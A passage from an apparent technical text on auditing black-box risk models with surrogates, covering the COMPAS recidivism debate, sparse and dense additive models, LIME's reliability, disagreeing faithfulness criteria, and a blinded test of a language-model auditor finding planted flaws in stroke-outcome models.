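ProPublica also compared error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score. These comparisons show how the program's errors differed by race, but they don't identify the inputs behind those errors.

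The company, equivant, objected at once in its *Response to ProPublica*, which "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) also attributed that conclusion to faulty statistics. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters defended their choices, including grouping medium scores with high ones, which they had based on Northpointe's user guide. The three age bands became an issue later.

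### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that the bands had led ProPublica to a wrong conclusion about race. To show this, they first had to find out how COMPAS uses age, but they had data on only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items used in the two scores.

An ordinary surrogate would have been unreliable here. If younger defendants are more often out of work and COMPAS adds points for unemployment, a regression without employment data attributes some of the effect of unemployment to age. A more flexible curve doesn't help, because it only fits the combined effect of age and unemployment more closely.

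Rudin and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at the lowest scores instead of the average ones. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the raw violent score as

−w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each of the last three terms is a subscale, which summarises several questionnaire items. Only the two ages can lower the score. If a defendant's first arrest is the current one, the two ages are equal. If every subscale is also zero, the lowest possible value, the score is −(w₁ + w₂) × age, and nobody of that age can score lower. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lowest scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

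The line turned out to be bent, for both scores. Rudin and colleagues fitted these slopes to it:

| Score | Age range | Change in lowest raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Violent | over 47.9 | −0.026 |
| General | up to 33.3 | −0.056 |
| General | 33.3 to 49.8 | −0.033 |
| General | over 49.8 | −0.021 |

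The violent score falls with age about eight times as fast in the youngest group as in the oldest. The lowest violent score drops by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24, a range that ProPublica's regression treats as a single age, and by about as much between 25 and 40.

To read this edge as the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues had to assume that COMPAS is an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. They also assumed that only the two ages can lower a score, and that most ages include someone with the lowest value on every subscale. They could check the last assumption only for the items they had, which included none on education, work or drug use. They acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the reconstruction.

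The evidence for it is still fairly good. An earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker's *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), reports that at many ages several people on the edge had exactly the same raw score, as one would expect if they had all reached the minimum. Rudin, Wang and Coker also tested whether the bend comes from the larger number of young defendants, since bigger groups tend to contain more extreme scores. Limiting each age to 150 people left the edge almost unchanged.

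The edge shows the combined effect of current age and age at first arrest, because the two are equal for the people who define it. If COMPAS gives separate weight to age at first arrest, subtracting the edge removes too much or too little for people with earlier arrests. Rudin and colleagues looked for such a separate effect and did not find one.

### What remained after subtracting age

They subtracted the fitted edge from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal record and age, with and without race. The table gives the typical size of the prediction error (the root mean squared error) for four methods. Random forests and boosting combine many decision trees, and a support vector machine also fits curved relationships.

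| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Since race barely improved the predictions, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also reasoned that the missing items on work, education and drug use are probably correlated with race, so if those items had given Black and white defendants very different scores, race should have improved the predictions more.

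However, as with the portable-scanner flag, a small gain in average accuracy can hide a difference that matters. In the linear model for the general score, adding race lowers the mean squared error from 0.328 to 0.316. A gain of that size would result if the average scores of two equally large groups differed by about 0.22 after accounting for the other inputs. For a defendant under 33, being four years younger has the same effect. The errors don't show which group has the higher scores, or whether the difference comes from proxies in the unmeasured items.

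More surprisingly, criminal record also seemed to matter little. Rudin and colleagues had all four items of the subscale that feeds the general score, including past arrests and jail sentences, but these items predicted the remainder of the general score poorly. The violent scores had a clear lower edge when plotted against history of violence, but subtracting it made little difference to the researchers' predictions. They also found defendants with serious records and very low scores. One had the lowest possible violent score despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon.

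They suggest that their records or Northpointe's inputs may contain errors, or that the county may calculate the items differently. But poor records would not obviously explain the weak result for race. Black defendants in these data tend to have longer criminal records, so if the analysis measures those records badly, race should act as a proxy for them and look more useful than it is.

### The reply of the score's maker

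Jackson and Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal. They called the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and take it as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. They also point out that they had taken the guide's printed equation at face value, and that practitioners and reporters could easily do the same.

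Some of Northpointe's objections were technical. To test whether the remainder still depended on age, Rudin and colleagues had removed current age from the inputs but had always left in age at first arrest. This was a weak test because the two are correlated. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the analysis had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared for the criminal record, and they now think cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses the record. This weakens their earlier finding that the record hardly matters.

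The two sides also disagreed about the length of the 137-item questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier critique, says that the risk score does not use most of the items because they assess a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 but question whether even those are necessary, since models with far fewer inputs predict about as well.

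Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic, though defendants don't have that access. Rudin and colleagues mention Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered his data incorrectly. He knew about the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score.

### How a wrong age curve moves the race coefficient

Suppose a score ignores race and falls by 0.05 for each year of age. An analyst regresses it on race and a set of age bands. Within each band, Black defendants are on average three years younger than white ones. The regression treats everyone in a band as the same age, so the resulting score difference of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 becomes the coefficient on race. With the correct curve for age, that coefficient would be zero.

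In general, if the score is bR + f(A), where R is race and A is age, the estimated race coefficient is

b + Cov(r, f(A)) / Var(r)

Here r is the part of R that the fitted age terms can't predict. If those terms can reproduce f, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right. This is partialling out again, but now the age terms are too rigid to remove the whole effect of age.

Selection can then wrongly include race or wrongly omit it. With two equally large groups, race has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each band, so a coefficient of 0.15 gives a standardised effect of 0.075, and a lasso with λ = 0.05 would wrongly select race. If the score really does add 0.15 for white defendants, this exactly cancels the difference due to age, and the lasso wrongly drops race at any λ. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because the bands would still be wrong.

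This gives Rudin and colleagues a sound objection to ProPublica's regression. Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27 when COMPAS scored them, compared with 33 for white defendants, so they may well be younger within the bands too. (The 2018 version of the paper says that ProPublica assumed a straight line in age, and the 2020 version corrects this.)

Still, the age bands probably don't explain the whole race coefficient. In ProPublica's model, moving from the middle band to the youngest adds 1.308 to the log-odds of a higher score. The midpoints of those bands are about 35 and 21, so each year younger adds roughly 0.09. For the bands alone to produce the race coefficient of 0.477, the racial groups would have to differ in age by about five years within each band. Their median ages differ by only six years overall, and the youngest band spans only seven. Some of the coefficient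 could come from the unmeasured questionnaire items, or from prior offences, whose effect ProPublica's model treats as linear.

Rudin and colleagues also object that an accurate model containing race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, because a model without race can be about as accurate. But their own conclusion is limited too, because the accuracy of the model without race doesn't prove that COMPAS is free of proxies for it. They mention a separate analysis that looked at all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found the ones that rely most and least on race. This range is more informative for an auditor than a single coefficient.

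An auditor with a partially linear surrogate should therefore refit it with several versions of the flexible part. If race has a coefficient of 0.15 with three age bands and 0.02 with a smooth curve, the 0.15 mostly reflects the use of age bands. Inputs that the auditor treats as linear need the same check.

### A dense and a sparse model of the same data

Two additive models that both fit curves can also give different results for race. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) fitted several kinds of additive model to the records of the same 6,172 defendants. The models used six inputs, including race, sex and length of stay, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, rather than to predict the COMPAS score.

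The main comparison is between two versions of boosting in which each small tree uses a single input:

- The dense version takes the inputs in turn, so each of them regularly gets a chance to explain the remaining errors.
- The sparse version always picks the input that reduces the error most.

When two inputs carry some of the same information, the sparse version tends to attribute all of that shared information to the stronger one. The effect resembles that of the lasso, although there is no penalty that sets coefficients to zero.

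The two versions ranked defendants by risk about equally well. Among pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the dense model ranked 74.3 percent correctly and the sparse model 74.5 percent. But the dense model's curves showed clear effects of race and sex, while the sparse model's showed little or none. Another additive model, built from splines, showed a strong effect of race and was about as accurate as both.

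The sparse model's nearly flat race curve accurately shows how little the model uses race directly, but the data may still contain a racial pattern. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model may have absorbed the pattern through correlated inputs, where a reader is less likely to notice it. They therefore prefer the dense model for finding possible bias that people can then investigate, but they don't claim that its race curve is causally correct. Because of the Rashomon effect, many models that attribute the predictions to different inputs may be equally accurate.

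Chang and colleagues also propose a measure of how many inputs a model relies on. They remove all the curves, put them back one at a time in the most helpful order, and record how fast the error falls. A value near 0 means one or two inputs account for nearly all of the drop in error, and a value near 50 means the inputs contribute about equally. On the recidivism data, the dense model scores 18.3 and the sparse one 17.0. These scores are so close that an auditor who compared only them would probably not expect the models to treat race so differently.

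### Losses for small groups

The sparse model's predictions were worse for some groups than for others. Chang and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. They also removed race or sex from the dense model to see how much each contributed. The table shows the percentage change in loss compared with the full dense model.

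| Group | People | Sparse model | Dense model without race | Dense model without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | +0.49 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.72 | +0.06 | +0.57 |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.23 |
| Other | 343 | +1.45 | +0.31 | +0.95 |
| Asian | 31 | +6.48 | +6.08 | −1.14 |
| Native American | 11 | −2.26 | +1.39 | −5.32 |
| Women | 1,175 | +0.82 | −0.30 | +0.99 |

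For Asian defendants, removing race from the dense model raises the loss almost as much as switching to the sparse model does. This suggests the sparse model does worse for them mainly because it neglects race. For Native American defendants, the sparse model predicts better than the dense one. Chang and colleagues think this is because the sparse model also neglects sex, since removing sex from the dense model improves predictions for this group even more.

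Some of these groups are far too small to support firm conclusions. For the 31 Asian defendants, the average loss rose from 0.470 to 0.500, a total of about 0.93. A single defendant could account for that whole increase if the probability assigned to their actual outcome fell from 63 percent to 25 percent. For the 11 Native American defendants, the total change is only about 0.14. The table has no row for the remaining 509 people, whom ProPublica classifies as Hispanic, although they outnumber the three smallest groups combined.

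Better evidence comes from the Adult dataset of 1994 census records for 32,561 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The sparse model's loss was higher than the dense model's by 5.27 percent overall, 7.39 percent for women and 19.05 percent for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". The last figure looks especially large because the dense model predicted this group's incomes unusually well. In absolute terms, the group's loss rose by 0.027, about twice the overall increase of 0.014.

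Race explains little of this, since removing it from the dense model raised the group's loss by only 1.04 percent. Most of the sparse model's higher loss for the group must come from other inputs that it neglected or from how it fitted them. A reviewer who checked only whether the selected set included race would miss the cause. Comparing losses by group reveals the problem even when the reviewer doesn't know which input is responsible.

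Sparsity also doesn't always make a model less accurate about the underlying pattern. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from known additive models and measured how well each method recovered the true curves. In the worst cases, the sparse boosting model scored an average of 22.8 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for the dense one. The best score, 53.8, went to a method with a lasso-type penalty on the jumps in each curve, and that method also relies on relatively few inputs. The sparse boosting model's low score may therefore come largely from always picking the strongest input first.

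### The case for deploying a transparent model

Rudin and colleagues draw a different lesson from the recidivism data. They think courts should stop using secret models, so that nobody has to reconstruct one from its scores. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), a commentary on their paper, notes that they put transparency ahead of other forms of fairness.

Rudin and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't justify secrecy, because simple models based on age and criminal history predicted recidivism as well as complicated ones in several studies. One such model predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend this rule, but anyone who reads it can see that it uses sex, and a defendant can check the result by hand.

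Short models also reduce the chance of data-entry errors. If each item has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a form with 26 items has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one error, compared with 2 percent for a form with two items. Short models also help judges. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, so a judge has to combine the score with that charge and anything else the database lacks, such as a new treatment programme. This is hard to do without knowing how many points the defendant's age has already added.

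A readable model can still have unequal effects. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percent higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because Black defendants in the data were younger. An input audit takes a few seconds and correctly shows that the rule uses only age. The audit doesn't settle whether courts should use age this way, but it lets people debate that question knowing what the rule relies on.

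Much of the apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues comes from a difference in purpose. Rudin and colleagues want to know what a deployed model does to the person in front of the court, and a short published rule shows this in full. Chang and colleagues want to know what patterns the data contain, and a short list of inputs can be misleading for that purpose. A model can also be transparent without being sparse. With six inputs, the dense model is only six curves, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. With the 57 inputs of one hospital dataset that Chang and colleagues used, a dense model is much harder to read, so a shorter one is more useful.

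They disagree only about whether to deploy sparse models. Chang and colleagues object to deploying them as well as to exploring data with them, because a model that neglects an input may predict badly for the few people to whom it matters. Publishing the formula doesn't correct those predictions. Before approving a short model, a court should therefore fit a dense one to the same records and compare the two models' losses for each group. If the short model does clearly worse for a group of reasonable size, the court can add the missing input and still have a formula that defendants can read.

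### Later sparse additive models

More recent work supports the view that sparse additive models can be accurate. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, including Rudin, 2024) presents a method that builds each curve from steps and adds a fixed penalty, λ₀, for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. Unlike the lasso's penalty, this one doesn't shrink large coefficients. McTavish and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods, with much sparser models.

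Their main concern is missing data, which can hide what a model relies on. Analysts often fill in a missing value with an average or with a prediction from the other inputs. If they use a prediction, a curve that appears to show the effect of one input partly shows the effects of the others. Averages can also mislead, as Chang and colleagues found in intensive-care data. Doctors seldom measured a certain index of blood oxygen in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The dense model's curve for predicted risk dropped sharply at exactly that value because the model had learned that unmeasured patients were healthier.

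McTavish and colleagues give the model an explicit flag for each missing value and let that flag adjust the curves of the other inputs. With 17 inputs, this creates 306 groups of terms, so some form of selection is necessary. A reader of the finished model can see directly that it uses the absence of a measurement. McTavish and colleagues also prove that replacing every missing value with the correct one can make predictions worse, because the absence itself may carry information.

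Good overall accuracy doesn't resolve Chang and colleagues' objection, because their two models of reoffending also had nearly equal overall accuracy. The fixed penalty has the same weakness as the lasso penalty, since a coefficient stays in the model only if it lowers the average loss by more than λ₀. In the recidivism data, lowering the loss by 0.03 for each of the 31 Asian defendants lowers the average over all 6,172 people by only 0.00015.

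Additive models can also miss an input whose effect depends on a second input. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, try to find such inputs without testing every pair. They first fit a sparse additive model and keep every input with a nonzero curve. They then separate the inputs that act alone from those that act together, using a version of the lasso that keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients, and fit the final effects with small neural networks. In simulations, the method found most of the true effects and included almost no false ones.

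The first step works because inputs that interact usually also have nonzero average effects. Suppose an input adds 0.5 to a score for men and subtracts 0.5 for women. About 81 percent of the Broward County defendants are men, so if the input is unrelated to sex, its average effect is about 0.31, which an additive model can detect. If half the defendants were women, the average would be zero and the first step would drop the input. Hung and colleagues prove that the average effects vanish only under symmetry of this kind, and argue that such symmetry is rare in real data.

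A flag's effects cancelling out exactly is less rare in test data where an auditor has switched each flag on in a random half of the cases. If one flag adds 0.5 when a second is on and subtracts 0.5 when the second is off, the first flag's average effect in such data is zero, and both an additive surrogate and a lasso will probably miss it. If the auditor switches each flag on in only 5 percent of the cases, the first flag's average effect is −0.45.

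## Short explanations of a black-box model

A surrogate with only a few terms can rarely approximate a complicated model everywhere, but it may do well enough near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a single prediction of any model that accepts queries. LIME uses the lasso to select K features and reports a coefficient for each. In their experiments K was 6 or 10.

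### One refused applicant

LIME treats a case as a set of features that it can remove, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who scores above 4.5, and one applicant has a missed payment, high debts and a flagged postcode. The bank's model adds 2 points for the missed payment, 2 more for high debts if there is also a missed payment, and 1 for the postcode. The applicant scores 5 and is refused. LIME can't see this formula, so it works as follows:

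1. Make altered copies of the case, each with some of the features removed.
2. Query the model for the score of each copy.
3. Weight the copies by their closeness to the original. In this example, the weight halves with each feature removed.
4. Run the lasso on the weighted copies, and lower λ until K features have nonzero coefficients.
5. Refit those K features by weighted least squares, which undoes the lasso's shrinkage.

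LIME normally draws thousands of copies at random. With three features there are only eight possible versions:

| Missed payment | High debts | Flagged postcode | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 4 | 1/2 |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 1/2 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 1/4 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 1/4 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1/4 |
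| no | no | no | 0 | 1/8 |

With these weights the three features are uncorrelated, so each least-squares coefficient is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. The coefficients are 3.33 for the missed payment, 1.33 for high debts and 1 for the postcode. Each feature has a standard deviation of 0.47, so the missed payment enters the lasso at λ = 1.57, high debts at 0.63 and the postcode at 0.47.

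With K = 2, the explanation lists the missed payment and the high debts. It accounts for 87 percent of the weighted variance in the scores, but it leaves out the postcode. With a different postcode, this applicant would have scored 4 and got the loan.

### Strong inputs that LIME found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models when they knew which inputs the models used. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and let LIME list ten words (K = 10). On average, LIME found more than 90 percent of the words the classifiers used. The test favoured LIME because its list always had room for every word. With K = 6, LIME could have found at most 60 percent of the words when a classifier used ten.

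LIME's best-known successes involve inputs with large effects. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57 percent.

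In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Of 27 people who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues examine a whole model by choosing a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the important features. A feature counts as more important if it appears in many explanations. This saves the reviewer time, but a feature that matters in only a few cases has low priority, so the reviewer may never see a case that contains it.

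### When LIME recovers a model's inputs

LIME's version for tables divides the range of each numerical input into bins, four by default, because a number such as blood pressure can't just be removed. The surrogate's inputs then record only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original case. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients this produces when the black-box model is linear, but it simplifies the sampling and leaves out the selection of K features.

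With enough copies, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that input, but the ratio differs between inputs. Unused inputs get a coefficient close to zero. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight unused inputs, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although x₁ and x₂ have equally strong effects.

The proportion can even be zero. LIME's bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. When Garreau and von Luxburg lowered it from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation.

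For example, suppose an input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the case being explained has the value 0.43, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. The weights shift the average of the copies from 0 to 0.43/(1 + 0.53²) = 0.34, the middle of the bin. Copies inside the bin then have the same average value as copies outside it. A linear model gives both groups the same average score, so LIME assigns the input a coefficient of zero, however steep its slope. Garreau and von Luxburg expect that adding a penalty, as the lasso does, would make such zeros more likely.

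The default software measures distance by counting the bins in which a copy differs from the case. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, show that the bandwidth then has no effect on the coefficients for a linear model. Each coefficient is

slope × (average value in the case's bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

Suppose an input is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the case lies just above zero. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The case falls in the third bin, so the coefficient is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the case falls in the middle bin, so the coefficient is zero. In an experiment with ten such inputs, changing from four bins to five erased almost the whole explanation. For nonlinear models, the bandwidth still affects the coefficients and can reverse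 their signs.

LIME avoids this problem with text because it actually removes the words. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), when the model is linear, LIME gives each word a coefficient roughly equal to the model's own coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are common in the document but rare elsewhere.

In tabular data, an input may get a zero only because its value in that case is middling. An auditor should also explain cases with high and low values before concluding that the model ignores the input.

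### Reliability in later experiments

LIME's explanations also depend on how it makes the copies. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) explained 250 predictions of models trained on census records with six features. The baseline explanations used copies drawn from similar real records. Drawing a second sample from the same records changed which feature ranked as most important in 8 percent of cases. Shuffling the values of all the features changed it in 20 percent, and using LIME's own generator in 90 percent. Retraining can also make rankings unstable, but the models in this test stayed the same.

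The problem was hard to detect from the surrogate's fit. Burger measured the mean squared difference between surrogate and model on 50 real records near each case. It was 0.0064 for the baseline, 0.0066 after shuffling, and 0.0172 with LIME's own generator. That generator differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Average fit can also hide errors close to the case being explained. In another of Burger's experiments, on artificial data, local surrogates had a squared error of 0.109 near the case and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4 percent of the test points were near the case. The surrogates were logistic regressions, and Burger chose cases near the model's boundary between two classes, where the model is probably harder to imitate than elsewhere.

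*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also reports that LIME's errors were larger and more variable than those of a curved local surrogate, though the paper proposes that surrogate as LIME's replacement.

Some of the trouble comes from how readers interpret the explanations. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that used LIME or SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. They found that 42 percent treated explanations of the model as findings about the data. In simulations where the true relationships were linear, the explanations often got even the signs of the true effects wrong.

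An owner can also deliberately build a model whose short explanations omit an input the model uses. Burger notes that earlier studies have documented the manipulation of explanations.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

There are many ways to score how faithful an explanation is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared eight published criteria and sorted them into three families:

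- Correspondence criteria check whether the coefficients predict how the score changes when the inputs change. One of them, infidelity, is the mean squared gap between the predicted and actual changes.
- Dependence criteria check whether disturbing the listed inputs moves the score. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when they are removed.
- Retained-support criteria check whether the listed inputs are enough on their own. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the listed inputs remain, so a lower value is better.

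Shanklin and colleagues show with a small example that short explanations can contradict each other. A model gives a score of 20 when four features, A to D, are all present. Removing only A, B, C or D lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Three explanations assign different values to the features, and each lists the two features to which it assigns the highest values.

| Values for A, B, C, D | Listed features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
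|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The one that gives the exact value for removing each feature on its own is worst on the other two criteria, because the features interact. A and B together support a score of only 1, whereas C and D together support a score of 6.

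Shanklin and colleagues argue that no criterion is correct for every purpose, because a list of features can be read as different claims about the model. It might mean that the score depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. Whoever uses the explanation has to choose a meaning and justify it.

An auditor worried about false omissions has a fairly clear choice in a retained-support criterion that changes the unlisted inputs and measures how far the score moves. In the loan example, it would change the postcode and find a difference of 1 point. The criterion averages the differences over many random changes, so the auditor should also look at the largest difference.

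The choice is harder for notices that tell applicants why a lender refused them. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed selecting the reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the score for default risk, though neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

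Ranking each input by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in others. For example, if a model applies a penalty when either of two inputs is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't change the output.

### A high R-squared with a missing input

Many projects summarise faithfulness with R-squared, the share of the variance in the model's scores that the surrogate explains. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, averages LIME's local R-squared over all its test cases.

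R-squared can be close to 1 when an important input is missing. Suppose a flag is on in 1 percent of cases and adds 2 to the score. Everything else in the score has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to the flag. The flag contributes a variance of

2² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396

A surrogate that reproduces everything else perfectly but ignores the flag therefore has

R² = 4 / (4 + 0.0396) = 0.990

Such a surrogate predicts 0.02 too much for cases without the flag and 1.98 too little for cases with it. Burger points out that the overall squared error is the average of the two groups' squared errors, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.99 × 0.0004 + 0.01 × 3.92 = 0.0396. The squared error is almost 10,000 times larger for the flagged cases, but they have only 1 percent of the weight in the average.

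The same formula gives the largest effect that a surrogate with a given R-squared can miss if it gets the rest of the score right. The table expresses that effect in standard deviations of the rest of the score.

| R-squared | Flag on in 10% of cases | Flag on in 1% | Flag on in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

A reviewer would need a surrogate with an R-squared above 0.999 to rule out an effect of one standard deviation from a flag that is on in one case in a thousand. Few surrogates of complicated models come close.

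If the auditor oversamples the flag so it is on in half the test cases, its variance rises to 1 and R-squared falls to 0.80, which is much easier to notice. Averaging LIME's local R-squared over ordinary cases doesn't produce such a drop. The original version of LIME only removes features that are present, so it never switches the flag on for the 99 percent of cases without it. If R-squared is 1 for those cases and 0.80 for the rest, the average is 0.998.

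### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an auditor with query access could find faults that the researchers had put there. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, and trained eight models to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months from 25 clinical inputs. From each model they made three flawed copies, which gave 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. The flaws were of three kinds:

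- The model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a certain visual defect. The subgroups held 6 to 13 percent of the training patients.
- The effect of an established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, is reversed.
- The risk jumps up or down at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began.

The subgroup and jump flaws changed the prediction by 1 on the log-odds scale. Subtracting 1 on that scale lowers a risk of 20 percent to about 8 percent.

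The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra. It could write code to query a model with any patients it chose, but it saw only the predictions. For each model, it had to write a surrogate and list any problems. The prompt described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, and a program evaluated the results by rules Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand.

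The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 percent) and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest effect they reversed. A program written specifically to find the three kinds of flaw found all 24, but it had a list of established risk factors.

False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the judging program could check, 60 percent failed the check because the model's average behaviour didn't show a large enough effect. Most of these effects were real but small, typically tiny steps in models built from decision trees. For about 15 percent of the checkable problems, Liu and Yang could not find the reported behaviour in the model, though it may occur in the kind of patient that the auditor constructed. The auditor reported at least one problem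 in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. A reviewer would need to check each reported problem with further queries, which a program can do without data on patients' outcomes.

### Surrogate fit and detection

The auditor's surrogates reproduced the models well, with an average R-squared of 0.976. They were hardly short explanations, since the median surrogate had 128 terms. Fit varied by kind of model:

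| Kind of model | Average R-squared | Flawed models in which the auditor found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Additive model with some interactions | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

The only missed flaw was in the kind of model that the surrogates fitted best. One miss isn't enough to show that better fit makes detection worse, but it shows that a high R-squared doesn't guarantee detection. A surrogate can reproduce a reversed effect accurately, and the auditor may still not recognise it as a fault.

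The auditor can also find a flaw that affects very few patients. In one model, Liu and Yang reversed the effect of being unconscious, which sharply changed the predictions for only 1 percent of the training patients. The auditor found this flaw in all three runs. The rarity of unconscious patients in the records didn't matter, because the auditor could invent as many as it needed.

### Estimating the chance of a miss

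An ordinary audit can't show what share of a model's flaws it misses, because nobody knows how many flaws the model has. When researchers plant the flaws themselves, they know the total, and the share the audit misses estimates its chance of missing another flaw of the same kind and size.

In this test the auditor missed one flaw in 24, or about 4 percent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the repeats added almost no information about the miss rate. Liu and Yang's 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from 80 to 99 percent, so the miss rate could be as high as 20 percent. The specialised program found all 24 flaws, but its miss rate could still be 12 percent, since a program that missed that often would find them all about one time in 20. A tester would need 59 different flaws and no misses to show with similar confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

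The estimate may not apply to other flaws. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the flaws they introduced were large and that the prompt named the three kinds. Those flaws also changed how the models used legitimate clinical inputs, whereas a credit reviewer worries about an input that the model shouldn't use at all. The reviewer could add an effect of a forbidden input to copies of the bank's model, vary its size and the number of applicants it affects, and see how small or rare it has to be before the audit starts to miss it.

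## Tracing a language model's circuits with the lasso

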